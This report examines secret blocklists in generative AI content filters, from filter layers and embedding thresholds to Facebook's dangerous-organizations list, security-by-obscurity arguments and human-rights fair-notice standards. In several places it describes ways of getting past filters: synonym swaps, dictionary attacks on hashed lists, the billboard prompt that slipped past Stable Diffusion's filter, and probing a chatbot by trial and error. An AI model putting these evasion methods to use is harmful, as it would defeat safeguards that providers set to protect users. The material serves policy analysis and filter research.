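# Secret lists of blocked concepts in generative AI, and the concern that they hide political censorship

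## How generative models block content, and what is kept secret

Generative AI services, such as chatbots and image generators, use content filters to block some requests and outputs because of their content. The company or group that runs or releases the model (the provider) adds these filters. Some filters use a blocklist, a stored set of words, names or concepts, where a concept is an idea and not only an exact string of letters. Providers commonly publish the broad kinds of content they forbid, such as sexual images or hate speech, but many do not publish their blocklists.

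Defenders of keeping the list of blocked concepts secret argue that this spares users explicit material and makes the filter harder to evade. Critics answer that outsiders then cannot tell whether the list also blocks political concepts. This worry dates back at least to 2022, when *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, by Rando, Paleka and colleagues, noted that OpenAI had described the filter of its image generator DALL·E without naming the concepts it blocked, and that this had raised concerns about hidden censorship. How far the concern is justified depends partly on which part of a service stops a request, and whether that part contains anything an outsider could read.

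### The path of a request

The simplest way to block a prompt is to compare it with a stored list of words and reject any match. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025), a safety benchmark for image generators, calls this blacklist filtering. For example, a request for a photo of the prime minister slipping on ice at a campaign rally is blocked if "prime minister" is on the list, but passes this filter if the list contains only the politician's surname.

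Real services have used such lists for politicians. OpenAI acknowledged in its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) that it keeps "textual blocklists across a variety of categories". After a trial in which more than 100,000 requests produced about 3,500 images of public figures, it added an extended blocklist of specific public figures. The card lists none of the entries. It also describes a standard way around word lists, which is to ask for "red liquid" when "blood" is blocked.

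A classifier is harder to evade with a synonym because it scores the text as a whole instead of looking for a match. Developers train it on examples labeled, for instance, "violent" or "harmless". OpenAI's moderation tool for software developers returns categories and scores, and the developer decides how the application uses them. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*, the documentation for its Gemini text models, describes a filter that gives each answer one score for how likely it is to be harmful and another for how severe the harm would be. The filter blocks the answer once a score reaches a set threshold.

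Some newer systems use a language model to block content. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes "LLM-based policy checks" that can refuse a request before it reaches the image generator, and another model that examines the input text and images and the output image. Such checks do not need a word list. Their nearest equivalent to a blocklist is the policy text that the model applies, which the card does not include.

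If the request about the prime minister gets this far, the model receives it along with hidden instructions, which the provider, or a business building on the provider's model, places ahead of the user's message and does not normally show to the user. Google Cloud describes them as guidance on "preferred behavior and topics to avoid". A hidden step can also alter a request without stopping it. In the DALL·E 3 system, ChatGPT rewrote each prompt and removed the names of public figures before passing it on. A user who had typed a politician's name might get a picture of an anonymous man in a suit on the ice, with no notice that ChatGPT had removed the name.

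The model may also decline a request because of its training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes safeguards "baked into the model parameters" from external ones around a finished model. In the most common training method, people rate the model's answers and the developer adjusts the model towards the answers the raters prefer. If the raters reward it for declining requests for jokes about politicians, it will tend to decline them. This tendency lies in billions of numbers rather than in an entry for "prime minister", so even the provider could not print it out as a list.

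The last step is a check on the finished text or picture. OpenAI found that an early version of DALL·E 3 sometimes drew public figures the prompt hadn't named. No prompt filter could have caught this, so OpenAI added a classifier that removes such images after generation. Black Forest Labs, another maker of image models, returns the status "Request Moderated" when it blocks a request before generation and "Content Moderated" when it blocks the result afterward.

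Most blocks reach the user as a refusal, a visible failure to answer. A refusal can be an error, a fixed message, or a reply composed by the model. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) calls refusals hard censorship, and calls the omission or downplaying of key facts soft censorship. Soft censorship overlaps with what this report calls reframing, a fluent answer that omits or recasts the sensitive facts without any sign that it has done so.

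Providers stack these layers because each one sometimes fails. This makes blocks harder to investigate, because the same blank result can come from any of five places, and perhaps only one of them contains a list.

### Embeddings and hashes

Embeddings partly determine what an outsider can learn from a stored list of blocked concepts. An embedding is a list of numbers, typically hundreds, that represents a text or an image. Texts and images with similar meanings have embeddings that lie close together.

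Suppose the blocked concept "riot" has the embedding (0.8, 0.6), and the service generates three pictures: a street fight at (0.6, 0.8), a picnic at (0, 1) and a peaceful protest march at (0.96, 0.28). The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. Because these embeddings are vectors of length 1, it can be calculated by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. The street fight scores 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96 against "riot", the march 0.94 and the picnic 0.60.

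With a threshold of 0.90, the filter blocks both the fight and the march. If the provider's rules permit pictures of marches, blocking the march is a false positive, meaning that the filter has blocked permitted content by mistake. A threshold of 0.95 allows the march but still blocks the fight. In both cases the list contains only the word "riot". Someone who could read the list but not the threshold could not tell whether the service allows pictures of protests.

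A hash is a code computed from a word, easy to compute and meant to be hard to reverse. The widely used hash function SHA-256 turns "hello" into a code beginning 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into one beginning 185f8db3. Similar words get unrelated codes, so a list of hashes catches only exact matches. A provider can put the list inside software without showing anyone the words. The software hashes each word of the prompt and looks for the result in the list.

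Hashing does little to hide entries that can be guessed. A person who suspects that "hello" is on the list can hash it and search the list for the result, 2cf24dba. In a dictionary attack, a computer does this for many likely words, and it can test every word in a dictionary within seconds. Rando and colleagues observe that stored embeddings of blocked concepts act as a kind of hash and have the same weakness, because few words are likely to be on such a list.

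### What a provider can disclose

People who ask a provider to be open about its filter may want different things. The least demanding request is for a list of broad policy categories. Google Cloud's adjustable filters have four: hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. OpenAI's card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 has nine, including "Political".

The reference pages of Google Cloud's *Vertex AI V1 API*, updated in November 2026, give "BLOCKLIST" as one possible reason for a rejected prompt. This means that the prompt contained terms from a "terminology blocklist", but the page does not list them.

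The categories a service says it blocks reveal little about its list of blocked concepts. For example, an imaginary chatbot called Lantern announces that it blocks sexual content, graphic violence and election deception. Under election deception, its list might contain only "forged ballot", "fake polling station" and "faked arrest of a candidate", or it might also include "recount", "general strike" and the name of the opposition leader. Lantern's public page would be the same in either case.

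The threshold determines how much each entry blocks, as the protest march example showed. Google Cloud is fairly open about its thresholds. Its business customers can choose to block at low, medium or high scores, and can see the scores for an answer. They can't choose a threshold for the filters that block child sexual abuse material and sensitive personal information. OpenAI's Images 2.5 card gives no thresholds.

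A provider can also give the reason for a particular block, in more or less detail. Black Forest Labs' messages identify only the stage. Google Cloud's codes include "OTHER" and a code for an unspecified reason. In *API Issue*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer who had asked for a television show of goth aerobics posted an error that gave the stage as "output" and the category as "sexual". The developer reported that the identical prompt produced a picture in ChatGPT. Knowing the category did not let the developer work out what in the picture had set off the filter, or why two OpenAI products gave different results. For Lantern, though, even a category alone would be informative. A user who typed only the opposition leader's name and got back "election deception" would have learned something that the public page concealed.

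The last kind of disclosure is a count of blocks. OpenAI (2024) estimated that in the month before that year's US election ChatGPT rejected more than 250,000 requests for images of five politicians, among them Donald Trump and Kamala Harris. This disclosure confirms that a political block exists, identifies five people it covers and shows its scale. Most counts are vaguer. The Images 2.5 card reports that the safeguards of the model's main version blocked 9.2% of the test prompts in the political category, while 90.4% led to a harmless picture and 0.35% let a forbidden one through. OpenAI wrote those prompts to provoke forbidden images, so the figures measure how much forbidden material gets through, not how much permitted political material the filter blocks.

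*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness, with separate ones for prohibited uses, the hidden system prompt, how the company enforces its usage policy, and enforcement statistics. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. None of the indicators mentions a blocklist or the threshold of a content filter, so a company could apparently score well while keeping both secret.

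### Where the model and the filter run

How much outsiders can find out without the provider's help depends on whether the model is closed or released. People can use a closed model only through the provider's service or software, and they cannot inspect its filters or its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Anyone can download the weights of a released model. If a separate filter comes with the download, it is easy to study and to remove. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, notes that users of released models can trivially disable external safeguards like content filters. Refusals learned in training are part of the weights, so removing them takes further work on the model.

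A company can release a model but run its own copy behind a filter that nobody else sees. A company that has published nothing about its filter can also install part of it on customers' computers. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) reported in *macOS 15.1 Beta 1* that a Reddit user had found Apple's hidden instructions in a folder on a Mac running a test version of the operating system. One file appeared to belong to a safety filter for image requests. It instructed a model to classify each request as safe or unsafe and listed twelve unsafe categories, including drugs, gore, hate, weapons, and terrorism or extremism. Politics was not among them. The file did not list blocked words, so finding out how broadly the model interpreted "extremism" would require testing it.

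A filter on the provider's server leaves no such file. Outsiders can send it requests and record the responses, but they can't see its rules, which the provider can change quickly.

### Political blocks and political censorship

People who argue about hidden lists often use "censorship" for any block they dislike. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit of the Chinese model DeepSeek, gives a common definition that is also broad: the suppression of content that someone deems objectionable, harmful or politically sensitive. That covers bans on both pornography and a dissident's name. Two narrower terms separate what a filter blocks from why. A political block is any block on political content, whatever its motive. Political censorship is a political block imposed because of the political subject or viewpoint, whether by state order or by the provider's choice.

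If a ministry orders a chatbot company to block the name of a jailed journalist, and the company complies only to keep its licence, this is both a political block and political censorship. The name is on the list because of its political meaning, even though the company has nothing against the journalist.

A company might block every question about abortion law and the leaders of all parties, without being ordered to, because it wants to stay out of the news. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions refusal as one way developers can avoid controversial answers. The company's block is political censorship under the definition because it chose those subjects for being political, even though many people would call it caution and point out that it favours nobody. One can fairly object that the term then covers both even-handed silence and the erasure of a dissident, which is far more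 serious, but the term doesn't indicate how serious a case is.

If OpenAI's account is accurate, its refusals to generate images of candidates before the 2024 election were political blocks with a protective motive. The company said its rule was meant to prevent deepfakes. The rule covered real people in general, so OpenAI would also have refused to generate an image of a film star.

A filter can also block political content by accident. When the filter with the 0.90 threshold stops the protest march, this isn't censorship, because nobody decided to block protests, but from outside it can look like bias. Rando and colleagues found a real example in the filter of the image model Stable Diffusion, which blocked some harmless pictures of Donald Trump in a swimsuit but none of Joe Biden, although every concept on its list was sexual. A user who saw only the results would have had good reason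 to suspect political bias until they saw the list. But if a provider learns that its filter blocks marches and leaves the threshold alone to avoid the trouble that protest images might cause, the block becomes deliberate, even though the list hasn't changed.

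## The case for withholding the list

The team behind Stable Diffusion gave two reasons for hiding the concepts its filter blocks. When Rando and colleagues shared their findings in 2022, the team said it had wanted to limit users' exposure to explicit content. According to the model's documentation, the concepts were "intentionally hidden to reduce the likelihood of reverse-engineering this filter". The user natolambert proposed this description of the filter in *Add safety module functionality to readme* on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and a maintainer accepted it.

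Withholding the list can both spare some people words they don't want to see and hinder others who would reverse-engineer the filter to get the blocked pictures. A provider could also argue that some entries name private people or concern illegal material, and that publishing the list would start an argument over every entry.

### Explicit words

Rando and colleagues accepted that sparing users explicit content was a valid aim, but thought the harms of secrecy outweighed it. In their own paper, they put a warning in front of links to violent and sexual pictures made with the model, and a provider could easily do the same with its list. It could keep the words out of the main code, where a programmer might come across them while fixing something else, and offer them as a separate download behind a warning.

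Hiding the list also concealed very little. Rando and colleagues cite public collections of obscene words, including one from the stock photo company Shutterstock. After releasing their paper, they learned that Stable Diffusion's concepts were already in plain text in an online repository of LAION, the organization that assembled the model's training images, although the filter's documentation did not link to that repository.

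A warning works less well for slurs. Facebook removed a video of Colombian protesters because their chant about the president contained a word on its secret list of banned slurs. In 2021 the Oversight Board, which Facebook set up to review its decisions about posts, asked the company to publish some examples from the list. The company, which changed its name to Meta that October, answered in its *Colombian Protest Video* that "the mere mention of these terms can be demeaning" and could create an atmosphere of intimidation. A warning prepares readers for the insult, but the company has still put it on its official rules page. That is a fair reason not to print hundreds of slurs there, but a weaker reason to refuse the few examples the Board requested, which were to include words that are harmful only in some contexts.

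In any case, this argument only covers offensive entries. If Lantern, the imaginary chatbot, blocks "general strike", nobody needs protection from reading that entry.

### Evasion

The evasion argument is clearest for a filter that matches exact words. Suppose someone wants Lantern to write a false notice that a polling station has closed. With the list, they can see that "fake polling station" is blocked and "voting centre shut by police" is not, and get the notice on the first try. Without it, they have to guess, which takes time, and every failed guess leaves a record on Lantern's servers that might lead the provider to suspend the account. The list is less useful for evading a filter that compares embeddings.

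Secrecy did very little to protect Stable Diffusion's filter. Anyone who ran the model on their own computer could switch the filter off. Rando and colleagues recovered the hidden concepts, and also found that people could get past the filter with simple changes to a prompt, without knowing what was on the list. Secrecy did hinder developers who kept the filter on. In the Hugging Face discussion, one user asked for "at least broad hints" of what it detected besides nudity, since people might want to be sure that it stopped certain things, or to know whether it hid too much. The filter did not check for violence, which a developer building a picture app for schools would have wanted to know.

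On a closed service, secrecy probably deters some people who would look up a list but would not try five different wordings. It has no effect on users who never read documentation, and it only slows down persistent ones. It is unclear how many people fall between these two groups, and a provider that relies on this argument should have a rough estimate.

The risk of evasion is a much better reason for hiding code words. Suppose a group that trades in child abuse images invents an innocent-looking name for them, and a provider finds out and adds it to its list. If the provider published the entry, the group would know that it needed a new name. Kerckhoffs's principle, a standard objection in computer security to relying on secrecy, holds that a system should stay secure even when its design is public. But the principle allows for secret keys, and a newly discovered code word is more like a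 key than a design. The word "naked" is not like a secret key, because everyone already expects an image filter to look for it.

### Facebook's list of dangerous individuals and organizations

Evasion is also a more serious worry when the list names organized groups that would read it. The best documented case comes from social media. The Intercept's *Revealed* (2021) traces it to 2012, when Facebook banned organizations with a record of terrorism or violent crime. By 2021 this had grown into the Dangerous Individuals and Organizations policy, backed by a secret list of more than 4,000 people and groups. Nobody on the list could have an account. It also restricted what everyone else could say, according to three tiers:

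| Tier | Who was in it | What other users could say |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Alleged terrorist, hate and criminal groups and their members | No praise or support, even for nonviolent activities |
| 2 | Mostly armed rebels who attack governments rather than civilians | Praise for nonviolent actions, but no "substantive support" |
| 3 | Groups that repeatedly break the rules or seem close to violence, including many US militias | Free discussion |

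Facebook published the general policy but not the names on its list, so a user could break the rule without knowing it applied. In October 2020 someone posted a quotation, wrongly attributed to the Nazi propaganda minister Joseph Goebbels, about appealing to emotion instead of intellect. The user meant to criticize Donald Trump's presidency. Facebook deleted the post because Goebbels was on the list, and it treated any quotation from a listed person as support unless the user said otherwise. The public rules did not mention this. In January 2021 the Oversight Board's *Case Decision 2020-005-FB-UA* ordered Facebook to restore the post. The Board reasoned that people can follow rules on speech only if those rules are clear, precise and public. It recommended that Facebook publish the list, or at least examples from it.

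According to Meta's *Case on a Nazi quote*, the company first answered in February 2021 that, before publishing anything, it wanted to be sure the information would not help "bad actors" get around enforcement or endanger its employees. The Board repeated the recommendation that summer, in a case about the imprisoned Kurdish leader Abdullah Öcalan. Facebook (2021) answered that publication might put its teams at risk and "pose a tactical challenge to our ability to stay ahead of adversarial shifts". Brian Fishman, who ran the company's counterterrorism policy, gave The Intercept similar reasons and added a third, "limiting legal risks".

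The danger to employees would be a very good reason to withhold the list if it were real, since the list includes drug cartels and armed groups. The Intercept reported that Facebook did not provide information about any specific threat. The reasoning is also flawed, because a cartel whose accounts keep disappearing can work out that Facebook has banned it even if the company doesn't publish its name. An ordinary user who loses a post after mentioning a little-known group once is the least likely to work out that the group is banned.

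In October 2021 The Intercept obtained and published a snapshot of Facebook's list. Nearly 1,000 of the terrorism entries cited a public US Treasury sanctions list as their source. The list included well-known terrorists, but also charities, hospitals, more than 200 musical acts, the Iran Tractor Manufacturing Company and a 14-year-old Kashmiri child soldier who had already died. Legal experts who reviewed the material argued that the strictest rules fell mostly on Muslim, Black and Latino communities, while largely white US militias were placed in the lenient third tier. Facebook denied giving right-wing groups special treatment and pointed to the more than 250 white supremacist groups in its highest tiers.

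The leak showed some people why they had been having trouble. Global Voices' *Facebook’s ‘Dangerous Individuals and Organizations’ list concerns Oromo users in Ethiopia* (2021) reported that the list included the Oromo Liberation Army, an Ethiopian rebel group. Some Oromo users complained that they could not mention its name. Secrecy had also made mistakes harder to spot. In May 2021 Facebook deleted posts by Palestinians about violence at Jerusalem's Al-Aqsa Mosque, apparently because staff confused the mosque with a listed organization that had "Al-Aqsa" in its name. A user who could read the list might well have noticed the mix-up.

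In November, about a month after the leak, Meta (2021) marked the Board's recommendation "No Further Action" and decided not to publish any more detail about whom it had listed. It repeated its concerns about safety and adversaries but gave no example of a group that had used the leaked list to escape detection, or of an employee whom the leak had put in danger. The lack of examples counts against the company's argument, but not decisively, because evasion is hard to trace, a month is a short time, and a company might keep a threat against its staff quiet. A leaked list also goes out of date, whereas an official one would need regular updates, and a newly listed group would learn from each update that Facebook had noticed it.

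The company has since become somewhat more open about the process, agreeing in 2024 to explain in more detail how it adds and removes groups. The Oversight Board's *Symbols Adopted by Dangerous Organizations* (2025) notes that Meta had committed to link its rules to the US government's public terrorism lists. There is no equivalent public list for hate groups. The decision also describes another unpublished list, of symbols associated with banned groups and ideologies, and the Board asked Meta to explain how it compiles and enforces that list. In its own *Symbols Adopted By Dangerous Organizations* (2025), Meta promised to consider how much it could publish while "protecting the integrity of our internal systems". A year later, in August 2026, Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations* still listed this request as "Assessing Feasibility".

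Only part of Facebook's case applies to generative AI. Facebook's list mostly named real people and organizations, some of them violent, who might try to evade the filter or take revenge on staff. A list of sexual words doesn't name anyone who could retaliate. If an image generator blocked the names of cartel leaders, its provider could make Facebook's argument about employee safety, but would need to explain why the cartel would care more about a published entry than about the block itself. The consequences for users may also differ, since a user who broke Facebook's hidden rule could lose their account, while one who triggers an image filter may only get a blank picture.

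### Private names and illegal material

Users have found several names that ChatGPT would not write. A provider might block a private person's name because its chatbot has invented crimes about them, and publishing that entry would draw attention to someone who had asked to avoid it. Coded terms for illegal material raise a similar problem, since people could use a published list to search for that material.

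These are good reasons to withhold particular entries, but they don't justify hiding the rest. The Intercept published Facebook's whole list with only minor redactions and edits. Many entries had included passport and phone numbers, which Facebook appeared to have copied from the government's sanctions list. A publisher can delete a phone number but keep the name, or replace a name with a note that it was removed.

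An entry can also be legal to print even if it helps to block illegal pictures. Stable Diffusion's filter had 17 ordinary concepts and three "special care" concepts that stood for depictions of children. When a picture came close to one of those three, the filter became stricter about sexual content. Words that describe children are harmless by themselves, and a provider could explain this safeguard without showing anyone an abusive image or a new code word.

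Lantern could therefore publish 200 entries and state that it was withholding nine names of private people and 31 terms for child abuse material. Readers would have to trust those labels, and the opposition leader's name might be among the nine. But someone outside the company could check the 40 withheld entries in an afternoon, which is much less work than investigating a filter whose whole list is secret.

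### Disputes over entries

Publishing a list would cause arguments. Facebook's list included two anarchist publishers, Crimethinc and It's Going Down, under the label "armed militias". When The Intercept told them, both denied being armed or militias. It's Going Down described itself as a platform for news and opinion, and Crimethinc compared itself to other left-wing publishers. Facebook did not address questions about why it had chosen the label. The list had more than 4,000 entries, so handling complaints about even a small share of them would be a lot of work.

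Companies are open about wanting to avoid trouble over politics. David Holz, the founder of the image generator Midjourney, wrote, "We just want to minimize drama," in a remark quoted in PetaPixel's *Midjourney Bans AI Images of Chinese President Xi Jinping* (2023). He was explaining why the service blocked pictures of Xi, not why it kept anything secret, but the same motive could lead a provider to hide a list. Meta has taken the worry about public reaction further. In 2024 the Board asked it to publish only how many entries each tier had, and how many it had added and removed in the past year. Meta refused, arguing in its *PAO on the treatment of the term “shaheed” (شهيد)* that such figures, without the full list, had "the potential to be misinterpreted", even though Meta itself was withholding the full list.

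One argument for withholding the list is that secrecy protects users, not just the provider. If the list were public, staff might have to spend their days answering complaints about it, leaving less time to look for real threats. A well-organized group might campaign until the provider removes it from the list, while a harmless group with fewer supporters stays on. Governments might also check which of their opponents are missing and press the provider to add them.

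Legal risk is harder to assess, because Fishman did not specify the risk in his statement. One possibility is a libel suit, since a publisher that Facebook publicly called an armed militia might well go to court. Such a suit would endanger the company, but it would also give the publisher a remedy.

After the leak, Facebook defended the list itself by citing its obligation to follow US law on terrorist groups and others under sanctions. Just Security's *So, What Does Facebook Take Down?* (2021) disputes this. Hundreds of the people and groups on the list had no US designation. Even for those that did, the article argues, the law does not require a platform to delete praise from someone unconnected to the group, since the crime of "material support" for a terrorist group requires coordination with it. Facebook could have referred complaints to the Treasury if the law had dictated the entries,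 but it had chosen many of them itself and would have had to defend those.

On balance, avoiding disputes mainly protects the provider. Some of the complaints would be correct, and secrecy prevents those too. Just Security points out that Meta's list still included the FARC, a Colombian rebel group that had signed a peace agreement in 2016, although the US government still listed it too. Meta said in its 2024 reply that it was completing a process to audit the list and remove entries that no longer met its criteria. People who live where the groups operate are often best placed to find such entries, but they can't report them without seeing the list.

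A provider could limit the work of handling appeals without hiding everything, for instance by hearing appeals only from people and groups on the list, or by reviewing disputed entries once a year. The amount of work also depends on the size of the list. Thousands of political organizations would keep an appeals team busy, but Stable Diffusion's filter had only 20 concepts, and none was a person or organization that could appeal.

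## The case for publishing the list

Some of the critics' best arguments against secrecy would apply even to a list with nothing political on it, such as a list of swear words. These arguments concern the security of the filter, the developers who build on a model, and the users who have to follow its rules.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. The second was that a cipher must not depend on secrecy and must cause no trouble if it falls into enemy hands. The enemy can know everything about it except the key, a short secret that the sender and receiver share. Two people can change a key in a minute, whereas armies that used large codebooks had to write and distribute a new one if the enemy captured a copy.

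*The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025), which applies the principle to AI, concedes that hiding a well-built system can make it harder to attack, because attackers first have to find out how it works. But it argues that secrecy tends to weaken systems indirectly over time. A provider that relies on a hidden list has less reason to fix a filter that fails once someone has read the list, and outsiders can't point out the list's mistakes.

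A defender of secrecy can accept the principle but argue that the blocklist is the key. The provider could then publish how its filter works, including the threshold, and hide only the entries.

But a good key has two properties that most blocklists lack. According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing the defenses of machine-learning systems, the defender must be able to replace the secret easily if it leaks, and an attacker must not be able to extract any of it by querying the system.

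When a random key leaks, its owner can generate another that works just as well. If "naked" leaks from an image filter's list, the provider can't replace it with an unrelated word, because the filter still has to block images of naked people.

Common words are also easy to extract. Someone who typed one word into Lantern, the imaginary chatbot, every ten seconds would get through the 10,000 most common English words in about 28 hours, whereas nobody can try all of the roughly 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values of a 128-bit key. If Lantern compares embeddings, near misses help too, since it may block "nude" because "naked" is on the list. By contrast, a wrong guess at the key of a good cipher reveals nothing about the right one, even if only one digit is wrong.

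The provider can suspend anyone who types dictionary words for hours to find out which are blocked, and a criminal group's new code word is hard to guess. But the provider can't replace the entry for that code word, because the group chooses the next one.

### Rules and signals

The writer Cory Doctorow applied the security argument to social media in Pluralistic's *como is infosec* (2022). He argued that secrecy stops some rule-breakers, but that committed trolls have time to create throwaway accounts and find the limits by trial and error. Their victims never learn the rules, so a harasser can goad someone into breaking one and then report them. That tactic hardly matters in a private conversation with a chatbot, but someone who has spent a week testing Lantern still knows much more about what it blocks than a teacher who has asked it one question.

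The best reply to the case for publishing is Alec Muffett's *Abuse Prevention is Tradecraft*. Muffett had written software at Facebook that produced signals for detecting abuse, which he compared to a poker player's "tells". He argued that a platform should publish its rules but not these signals, which change from week to week. In his view, withholding them is no more "security through obscurity" than keeping a password secret. He argued that publishing them in full would cause a surge of abuse, and that governments would then demand illiberal remedies such as digital identity cards.

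The distinction is useful, but a blocklist can contain both rules and signals. On Lantern's list, "general strike" works as a rule because it determines what people can discuss. "G3neral str1ke" is a signal that someone is trying to get around that rule. Lantern could publish the first and hide the second. Muffett also wrote that Facebook "does not keep its rules secret", but this was too generous because the company had a secret list of dangerous people and organizations.

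Spam filters offer some evidence about what happens when the rules are public. SpamAssassin, a free spam filter, publishes its rules, and Apache SpamAssassin's *Wouldn't a secret ruleset work better?* explains why. Many spammers never read them. One rule looked for "My Wife, Jody", a phrase from 1990s spam, and kept catching messages for many years. AOL kept its filter secret, but spammers got around it anyway. They apparently worked out by trial and error that it compared hashes of messages, and added text to defeat the comparison.

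The same project also produced evidence for secrecy. In a discussion with Justin Mason in *Rules Project*, Loren Wilton reported that a rule posted on the users' mailing list usually lost about 80% of its effectiveness within 16 hours. The rules were also in the software, which anyone could download, yet that seemed to do no harm. Wilton gave no data for the 80% figure and could not explain the difference. If the report is right, it matters how easily evaders come across an entry, as well as whether it is public. Mason agreed that there was a problem but thought the rules should stay open, partly because openness brought new people into the work. Mason proposed publishing new rules fast enough to keep up with evaders.

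Spammers probably adapt faster than most people who want a blocked image, because they make money from every message that gets through. An organized group trying to fake election notices might adapt just as quickly.

The comparison with ciphers has a more basic limit, because filtering requires a judgment about which content is acceptable, and people disagree about that. A cipher scrambles every message in the same way regardless of its content, and the receiver can check that the key recovers the original.

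The security argument for publication is weaker for blocklists than for ciphers in one respect. A good cipher stays secure after its design is published because nobody knows how to undo the calculation in a reasonable time without the key. Blocklists lack this protection because people can describe a naked man without using the word "naked". Experts could study a published blocklist for years without making the filter unbreakable.

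Critics also have a reason to publish the lists that doesn't apply to ciphers, because outsiders can correct bad judgments about which terms belong on them. The Oversight Board overturned Meta's decision in a case about a Kenyan term on one of the company's slur lists. Equivalent terms in other Kenyan dialects typically express political criticism, and a Kenyan coalition on freedom of expression had not found the term to be hate speech. The Board wanted Meta to involve people from the country in choosing and auditing entries. In a case about a post on Arabic slurs, the Board asked Meta to explain publicly how it creates and enforces these lists. In *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Post Containing Pictures*, Meta promised an overview of how it develops them, but that would still leave the entries hidden.

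### Developers who build on a model

A developer who builds an app on someone else's model needs to know what the model's existing safeguards miss to decide which ones to add. Rando and colleagues argued that poor documentation of Stable Diffusion's filter, which ignored violence, had kept developers from assessing the risks and adding stronger filters. They proposed applying several practices from computer security to both closed and released models.

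They wanted model developers to document their safety measures openly and to keep a public, regularly updated record of known failures, based on the CVE system, a public catalog of software flaws. They also wanted teams to have a formal security policy and a dedicated contact, so that anyone who finds a flaw can report it responsibly.

They also proposed releasing models in stages and considering safety from the start, for instance by removing sensitive pictures from the training data. Stability AI, the company that released Stable Diffusion, announced a limited release for researchers on August 10, 2022, and published the full model 12 days later. According to Rando and colleagues, the limited release did not include the filter until three days before the public one, so the researchers had very little time to find the filter's flaws.

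The record of failures might be more useful to a developer than the list, because the list doesn't show what the filter misses. Someone who reads "naked" on the list will probably assume that the filter catches naked people. When Rando and colleagues asked for a picture of a street with a billboard showing a naked man in an explicit pose, the filter missed the explicit result around half the time, because the street and the billboard had moved the picture's embedding away from the blocked concept.

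The list is more useful for identifying what a filter blocks unnecessarily. Suppose a county election office builds a voter helpline on Lantern, and "recount" is on the hidden list. Voters who ask how a recount works get an error, and the office sees "election deception" in its logs. It may well conclude that the voters were acting in bad faith. If the office had read the list, it could have chosen another chatbot or written its own page about recounts before election day.

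A provider can reply that developers need much less than the whole list. If they had been told in one sentence that Stable Diffusion's filter ignored violence, they would have known to add their own filter. Developers can also test the filter themselves, but they will only find the problems they think to test for. The election office, for example, would probably ask about polling hours and might never try "recount".

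The provider can also object that attackers could learn what works from a record of failures. If a flaw is easy to fix, the provider can fix it before disclosing it. The billboard trick was harder to fix because it exploited the way the filter compared whole pictures with short phrases. For a closed service, that difficulty is a fair reason to delay publishing the exact prompt, but not to hide the general weakness from developers who rely on the filter.

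### Fair notice

Human rights law requires states that restrict speech to let people know the rules. Article 19 of the United Nations' *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966) protects the right to seek, receive and impart information. Under Article 19(3), a state can restrict this right only if the restriction is "provided by law" and necessary for a permitted aim, such as protecting national security or other people's reputations.

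Under the UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 34* (2011), a rule counts as a law only if it is precise enough for people to adjust their behavior to it, the public has access to it, and it doesn't give officials unlimited discretion. David Kaye, then the UN's independent expert on freedom of expression, concluded in *Report of the Special Rapporteur* (2018) that "secretly adopted restrictions fail this fundamental requirement."

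Suppose a parliament forbids chatbots to discuss any subject on a list that the interior ministry keeps secret. The law is public, but people can't tell from it what is forbidden, so it fails the test. The Committee allows states to protect voters from intimidation, but not to impede political debate, including calls to boycott an election in which voting is voluntary. If "boycott the election" were on the list, the restriction would probably violate Article 19 even if the ministry published the list.

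Lantern's owner doesn't violate the treaty if it draws up the same list without a state order, because only states are parties to the treaty. States must protect people from private interference with free expression, but only to the extent that the right can apply between private parties. Kaye therefore relies on the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which are not binding. Kaye argues that internet companies have such a large role in public life that their own rules should include the standards that bind states. This is an argument by analogy, and Kaye made it about social media companies, which moderate what users post.

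A company can answer that it is more like a newspaper than a government. An editor doesn't have to publish a list of subjects the paper will turn down, and a dissatisfied reader can buy another paper. US law gives this answer considerable support. *The Disintegration of Free Speech* (2026) argues that AI-generated content is protected speech, and that because courts treat content moderation as a form of editorial judgment, they will probably strike down state rules on it.

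This is a better answer to a legal demand to publish the list than to a moral one. Someone who gets an error from Lantern may not know whether the wording, a technical fault or a rule caused it. They can switch to a competitor, but they can't compare two chatbots' rules when both sets are secret.

The Santa Clara Principles apply the idea of fair notice to companies. Human rights organizations, advocates and academics launched them in 2018, and twelve major companies, including Apple, Google and Meta, have endorsed them. The second version, from 2021, asks companies to publish clear and precise rules, with examples of what they allow and forbid. It also asks a company that removes a post to tell the user which clause the post broke, how the company detected it, whether a state was involved and how to appeal. Companies can make exceptions, such as for spam, but should state them in their rules.

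If Lantern followed these principles, its error message to a union organizer who asked for a leaflet about a general strike would cite the clause on election deception, explain that an automated filter had applied it, and disclose any government request. The organizer could then ask a person to review the decision.

The principles don't explicitly require Lantern to publish its blocklist. They do call for disclosure of the "key criteria" that automated systems use, which might include the entries. But they define content as material that users generate, so they don't clearly cover a picture that a model made and a filter blocked. The Santa Clara Principles' *A Note to Regulators* asks governments not to turn the principles into law, partly because smaller services might be unable to afford to comply.

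AI companies have done poorly at giving users fair notice. In *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI*, Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama (2024) compared the policies of six chatbots with human rights standards and concluded that the policies did not meet the legality requirement. They also found that none of the companies followed expert advice to define disinformation clearly and describe the harm it might cause. In a later review, Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025) gave each of eight models 64 lawful but controversial prompts. The models refused less often than those in the 2024 test, but the policies were still vague, so a provider can withdraw this added freedom with little notice to users.

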